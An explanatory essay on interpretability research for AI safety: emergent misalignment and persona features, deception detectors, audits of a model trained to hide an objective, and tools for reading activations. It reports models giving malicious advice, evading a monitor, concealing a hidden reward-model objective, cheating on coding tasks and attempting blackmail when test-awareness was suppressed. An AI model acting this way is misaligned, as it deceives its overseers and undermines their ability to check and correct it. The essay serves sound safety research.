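The best evidence that features in language models can reveal something like a goal comes from research on emergent misalignment. A model trained further on narrow examples of bad behavior, such as insecure code, can begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In one experiment from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

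Incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects had similar effects. So did reinforcement learning, in which the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. The researchers suggest that misalignment is easy to learn because training draws on something the model already represents.

To find out what had changed, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They kept 1,000 candidates, steered the model with each one, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They studied what these ten features represented only after selecting them. Several represented misaligned characters, and the researchers called the most effective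 feature the "toxic persona".

Adding the toxic persona's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined and distinguished these models from the others. It sometimes revealed misalignment before the ordinary tests did. Training on 200 benign examples was enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

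These results count against a strict version of the skeptics' argument, that nobody can learn anything about a model's broad tendencies without tracing a circuit. A single direction controlled behavior on many subjects, and the researchers didn't need to know how it worked. But they found it by comparing models before and after a change they had made themselves, then testing the effects of the features that stood out, rather than by reading labels.

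*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what labels contribute. The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. After this training, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. The researchers chose about 30 features per model from those whose activity had changed most, mainly because their labels suggested things such as jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal.

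Only 20% of the chosen features produced misalignment when the researchers steered with them. As a comparison, they also steered three of the models with random features that had changed by similarly large amounts:

| Model | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Each percentage is an average, across features, of the highest rate of misaligned answers a feature produced while the model remained mostly coherent. Labels therefore helped identify which features to test, but most features with a suspicious label had little effect. How much a feature's activity had changed during training didn't predict its effect.

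### Possible causes and usual causes

The largest effect that Vetter and colleagues found came from a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. The feature can cause misalignment, but this alone doesn't show that the harmful training worked through it.

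A better test is to remove the direction from a model that is already misaligned. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona passes this test, as do some of the features in the open models. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. But subtracting the features that produced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a feature works best when the feature causes misalignment in the same way as the training did.

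Another of their experiments bears on the difference between content and role. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training the models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The researchers don't yet know whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference.

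A feature that becomes more active during training might be a symptom of the change rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to rule this out by identifying a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then tests whether they are sufficient to produce the behavior, using random sets of the same size as a control. This is better evidence of a cause than finding directions that fit the behavior afterwards.

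*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a competing account of what the training changes, in which it damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart instead of just moving the assistant toward a harmful one. The paper proposes an experiment combining harmful training with a second objective that would keep the model's personas answering questionnaires as they did before. If the assistant still became more harmful while the personas stayed distinct, the damage would not be a necessary part of emergent misalignment.

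Even if a persona feature is the usual cause, it may not be a goal. A model that advises someone to rob a bank may be saying what a toxic character would say, without choosing the advice for its expected results. The difference between playing a character and pursuing a goal would be smaller in a model that acts over many steps, because consistently playing a power-seeking character would require choosing actions that lead to power. The persona feature would then be more like a switch that determines which goals the model acts on. People could tell from the feature's label that something was wrong, but they would still need to know what the feature activates to predict what the model would do next.

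### Features for roles

Optimists can also reply that a model that writes a liar's lines in one conversation and gives honest advice in the next must distinguish the two tasks, or it would mix them up. It may therefore have separate features for a character's lie, a lie it has noticed, and a lie it intends to tell. In a simple case of the same idea, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that a model could have one feature for the dog that bites and another for the dog that someone bites.

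At least one role seems to have its own direction. When a model declines a request, people might say it has decided to refuse, and researchers have found a "refusal direction" that reliably triggers this behavior. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) call this a simple correspondence because one internal variable matches one description of what the model intends. They warn that nobody has shown that every such description has a matching variable.

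People can also use the context to guess a feature's role. The online essay *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a hypothetical detector for "supervillainy". Nobody needs to worry if it goes off while a model writes a superhero comic, but if it goes off while the model helps plan a United Nations disarmament conference, people should discard the text and start again. Such a detector could give some false alarms, but it would have to miss very few real cases.

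This is a sensible safeguard, but a model can think about villains at a disarmament conference for innocent reasons, for example because a delegate plans to cheat. The safeguard also works only on conversations that people are monitoring, and it doesn't show what the model would do in situations that haven't arisen.

If a model has a feature for its own plans to deceive people, a correct label for that feature will reveal the plan, contrary to the skeptics' claim that labels alone can't reveal goals. But to justify the label "plans to deceive the user" rather than just "deception", researchers would have to show that the feature stays inactive when the model reads spy novels and that it leads to deceptive actions when it is active. This would require studying part of the computation. The vocabulary may therefore include goals, as the optimists claim, but people may be unable to establish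 that from example texts, as the skeptics claim.

### The missing examples of deception

Testing such a label requires examples in which people already know whether a model was trying to deceive someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples they need. Their paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

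They compare this with simpler cases in animals. A stick insect misleads predators only through its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, then play in the garden, because it has learned that whining opens the door. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One can tell the last two cases apart by changing what the other party believes and seeing whether the behavior changes. If the owner is clearly suspicious and the dog still whines, it has probably just learned a habit.

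Many examples from AI research are hard to classify in this way. One model learned to summarize loan applications in a setting that rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities but penalized any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor failed to catch this. The model might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have learned to write more harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation would be needed to tell.

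Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one popular test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a reason to mislead the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, his face "a mask of professional calm", and assures the president that everything is safe. The test would count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

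A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. But models playing characters in the honesty test nearly always gave their real identity once someone told them to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have believed that it was Qwen.

In all these cases, we can often infer beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. People who study animals can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and work out from its actions what it believes. People who study language models are unsure about both a model's beliefs and its desires, so the same false answer could come from a model that wants to mislead or from one that wants to help but is mistaken. Smith and colleagues expect clearer evidence from models that carry out tasks, because such a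 model's actions can contradict its statements.

This uncertainty affects detectors in practice. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers in twelve kinds of situation and trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to report whether they had lied. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, which is 50% for guessing. On the kinds of lies used in training, this chance rose from 60% to 95%, but on new kinds it reached only 70–75%.

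The detectors seemed to learn what particular lies look like. Training on cases in which a model denied that it could draw with text characters helped detect cases in which a model deliberately played bad chess, since both involve a false claim of inability. Training on lies about facts didn't help with role-play. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter of the initial ones changed when another AI model reviewed them with full information about each case. Some supposed lies may have been reflexes or changes of belief, so the poor results don't rule out a common internal sign of deception, though they show how hard it would be to confirm that someone had found one.

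These detectors judged conversations and did not read features directly, but testing the label "plans to deceive the user" would require the same kind of examples. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking others to find it, though they must still check that the training produced the intended objective.

### Goals without a place

A model's goal might be in neither a feature nor a circuit, though both sides have so far assumed that it is in one or the other. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that people can predict its behavior by assuming that it does. A system could meet this condition without any internal part that represents the desire.

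In Smith's earlier chess example, a program could regularly play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack, even though no part of the program represents them. Similarly, a model could consistently deceive people for many unrelated internal reasons. The cases would then share no common sign that a detector trained on some of them could use to identify the rest.

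A model's goal may not be located in any single feature or circuit. Angelou and Smith compare the search for a single internal site with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organized. If a goal is like that, someone could examine each circuit separately, understand them all, and still overlook the goal.

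In the worst case, no description of the relevant computation would be much shorter than a full run of the model. Angelou and Smith give the example of the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Patterns called gliders move across the grid, and people can use them to make predictions even though gliders aren't part of the rules. Similarly, a goal could be a real and useful pattern in a model's behavior even if no part of the model corresponded to it.

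There may also be no exact fact about which goal a model has. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work without a key card and says it is at home, but who may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Two descriptions of a model's goal might likewise fit everything it would do in the situations people care about. People could act on either description, so this need not matter for safety unless the descriptions differ about some untested situation, as the rules for revealing a password did.

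None of this shows that language models' goals are so spread out. The refusal direction and the toxic persona suggest that training sometimes gives a broad tendency a simple internal cause. Researchers will have to test whether this is true for each kind of behavior separately.

Angelou and Smith propose dividing strategic deception into abilities that are easier to study. To deceive someone strategically, a model would need to represent the world, its own situation and the other person's beliefs. It would also need to pursue an aim over time and might need to hide its reasoning. Some of these abilities may have simple internal counterparts even if deception as a whole does not. But most of them are also useful for honest work. A good tutor has to know what a student believes, so finding that ability in a model would show that it could deceive the student, but not that it has a goal that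 would lead it to.

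## What reading activations has achieved in safety audits

To detect a problem they can already describe, auditors need a reliable signal and some examples to test it on. To find a problem nobody has thought of, they need a method that can show them something they didn't ask about. To show that a model has no serious problem, they would also have to know that the method misses nothing important. Since 2025, researchers have tested how much of this they can do by reading activations while most of the circuits that produce them remain unexplained.

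### A model with a hidden objective

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective for others to find. The objective was to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and the model was trained to hide this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. It also exploited biases they had left out of the second stage, so it seems to have learned the general aim as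 well as the 47 specific behaviors.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its activations and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from reading activations, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in later experiments, AI agents acting as auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way of searching those documents. In a real audit, perhaps nobody will know which documents matter, or whether any single set of documents caused the problem.

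### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a known problem in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. The team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

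score = w · h + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates labeled examples of harmful and harmless requests. A classifier based on a sparse autoencoder does the same with the strengths of a few features. It might work better on new kinds of request, because a feature for harmful intent could capture what harmful requests have in common, while a probe could learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

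The probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. No single autoencoder feature did as well. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar requests but clearly less well on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct some of each activation, which is called the error term. Probes that the researchers trained on the reconstructions alone also did worse on new kinds of request, so the error terms must have contained useful information about harmful intent. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its experiment compared two ways of using activations, so it doesn't show whether either works better than an AI model that just reads the request.

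Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They argued that anyone who can describe a concept such as harmful intent can collect examples of it and train a probe. Without knowing what is wrong with a model, an auditor has no examples to collect but can still look through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. This argument fits the discovery of persona features, which researchers selected by their effects before knowing what the features represented. It also suggests that sparse autoencoders should help auditors find a hidden objective, but later tests did not support this.

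### Steering against evaluation awareness

Behavioral tests are less informative if a model recognizes them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often said that it was probably being tested. It behaved well in these tests, but people who saw only its answers could not tell whether it would have behaved as well if it had thought the situation was real.

Anthropic's researchers therefore steered the model. They found a direction for evaluation awareness by subtracting the model's activations on prompts without signs of a test from its activations on prompts about being tested, then suppressed that direction while the model ran. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the measured rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

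The researchers needed only a description of what they wanted to suppress and prompts that differed in that respect, not a dictionary or a circuit. The result shows that the perfect score without steering overstated how well the model would behave. However, the 8% rate comes from a model with altered activations, and steering can have side effects, so it does not estimate how often the unaltered model would misbehave outside a test.

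### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published a richer way to read activations in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder has no fixed list of features. It consists of two further-trained copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the activation reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to reduce the average of

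‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. They reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjust the reconstructor to make better use of them. Before this, they train both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. That first step is enough to account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the later training raises this to 60–80%.

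A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two copies could, for example, develop a private code that stores information in the order of the paragraphs. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

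The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as not really an English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

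In another case, Claude worked out that the answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but a tool the researchers had rigged returned 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that Claude had computed its answer before using the tool and later looked back at that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It included features for both numbers, and the earlier answer had more influence.

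### Looking for the objective again

The hidden-objective model was a harder test. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could converse with the model and use different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about biases in reward models and was exploiting them, not just find individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not see the training data won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic data did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

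This is an advance on the earlier audits, in which success depended on the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model it described, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the extra training taught it to express this knowledge. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. Agents that could search the first-stage documents found the Oxford study almost at once without the new method.

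A success rate of 15% is useful for finding problems, because people can investigate each discovery further, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no problems. If auditors think there is an even chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their method finds such objectives 15% of the time with no false alarms, then finding nothing lowers that chance only from 50% to about 46%. Repeating the audit would lower it further, but not by much if every attempt misses the same kinds of objectives.

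The researchers also used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't express. They took 50 random tokens from each of its answers, read the descriptions at those tokens, and counted an answer as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. By this measure, Claude showed awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming ability, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

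These figures can't be checked against Claude's actual beliefs, so the researchers tested the measure by making prompts more realistic or by steering the model toward or away from evaluation awareness. The measure generally moved in the expected direction. The researchers use it to compare situations, not as the probability that Claude suspects a test. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than Claude expressed openly, because it used only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long.

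### Invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Statements about broad themes were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved.

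People can check a statement about a text by reading the text, but they have no such check for a statement about what the model intends. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could guess a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study on the Alignment Forum, points out that even an implausible description may be true, since the model could be representing something unexpected. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

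One way to check a description is to edit it. For the rhyme about a hungry rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two activations. Claude changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had captured something Claude used.

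A natural language autoencoder describes the contents of one activation at a time. It doesn't show how the model computed that activation or what later layers do with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* makes a related criticism, that a description can mention an influence on the model without reporting whether that influence changed the outcome. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe how several layers change an activation, but this work is still at an early stage.

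The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. The researchers consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, let alone for monitoring a model throughout its training.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is much cheaper because it needs no second network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the final activation at the same position and at every later one. The result is a table of slopes, called a Jacobian matrix. They average these matrices over many positions in a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

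scores = W · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the model's final matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a small change in some direction raises the score of "spider" at a rate of 3 in one text and 1 in another, and changes the score of "eight" at rates of 2 and −2. The average is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens associates the direction only with "spider".

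The lens often shows words that occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. To test whether Claude used this word to answer, the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

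The directions for words account for at most 10% of the variance in activations but have an outsized effect on this kind of reasoning. The researchers also found directions for the unspoken step without using the lens, and split each into the part made of a few word directions and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed 61% of answers as expected. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed 28%, or 6% when the researchers kept it from affecting the relevant word directions in later layers.

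They compare this small, influential part of the activation to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the human brain has many specialized processes, and people become conscious of information when it enters a shared space that all of these processes can use.

### Words the model doesn't use

A word in the lens is not always a word the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, along with various tasks, and exchanged the direction for the passage's language with that for another. In one example, they replaced Spanish with French:

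| Task | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Say "hello" in this language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, but changing it made no difference to the last two. Someone who only read the list of words would not have known this.

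The lens can also miss information that a model has. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping one number's direction for another's didn't affect where Claude ended the line. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. Claude had some representation of the length in both cases, but it was visible in the lens only when Claude had to report the number or reason with it.

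The lens shows what the workspace contains and how those contents affect the model's words on average. By swapping words, researchers can also test single steps of a computation, such as the one from "spider" to 8, but they don't learn how the model performs that step or what puts a word into the workspace.

### Audits with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the hidden-objective model on ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?". "Reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its answers, and neither appeared in a comparison model without the objective. This single calculation takes little compute, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly words such as "AI", "chat" and "assistant", then guess how they were connected.

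A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, first from documents that described ways to cheat and then through reinforcement learning. When it began to answer harmless requests for code, the researchers found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in its activations. Many of these words already appeared before reinforcement learning, when the model had learned only from the documents. They became more frequent afterwards, so they contain some information about the model's training, but they don't show how far they reflect knowledge about cheating and how far a disposition to cheat.

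The lens also found signs of evaluation awareness in the blackmail test, where an executive who is having an affair plans to shut Claude down. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction. The share of trials in which Claude explicitly said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, compared with none before.

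In most of the remaining trials, Claude still refused because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behavior didn't depend only on recognizing the test. But auditors without access to its activations would have seen 180 trials with no blackmail. Even if Claude had believed every scenario, 180 independent trials without blackmail could not have ruled out a true rate of 1.6% with 95% confidence.

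### Objections to the lens

Neuroscientists have been enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain, with some reservations. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, known for their work on the brain's global workspace, exchanged ideas with Anthropic's researchers before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine where the analogy holds and where it breaks down, and propose further experiments. Gurnee and colleagues also list several differences. Signals in the brain circulate through loops, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialized processes competing for the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

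The lens's omissions are a greater concern for an auditor. It has directions only for single tokens, so an idea such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. *A Bag of Concepts?* suggests that the lens's list of words also doesn't show who has which role. Some readings make no sense. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that noise from some positions in the texts corrupts the average, and presented an improved version, the J++ lens, that mostly discards those positions.

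The most serious gap for safety is that well-practiced behavior may bypass the workspace, as line-breaking does. If training reinforced a harmful behavior often enough, the model might carry it out without any revealing word appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient, and they can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the workspace.

### Why two research teams changed direction

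Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now choose problems that matter directly for the safety of very advanced AI, and measure progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail.

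In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example because a simple method had solved an urgent problem. The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders also supported the change. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

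Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, but now favors research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted. He also wants to understand why efforts to shape a model's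 character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

These are reasons to use the available tools now, but unlike Nanda's judgment, they don't imply that full explanation is unachievable. Anthropic's new priorities are fairly close to Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new approach will gradually replace the old one. Research on a model's internals takes more resources than research on its behavior but is judged on the same tests, so the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay considers natural language autoencoders a failure both in practice and as a way to understand models, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. The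 essay is right that they fail to provide understanding, but it underrates their practical value, given the cases of the Russian answers and the hidden objective.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objects to asking in advance how research will be useful, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The comparison gives some reason for at least a few researchers to keep looking for a similar theory of neural networks while others work on urgent problems, though it doesn't show that such a theory exists.

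A model with a secret trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, so methods that depend on words could miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that mechanistic methods can detect some such triggers. Researchers also use mechanistic methods to check the newer ones. When Claude ignored the tool's answer of 492, the researchers had a plausible explanation from the descriptions, but they used an attribution graph to test whether Claude had really used its earlier answer.
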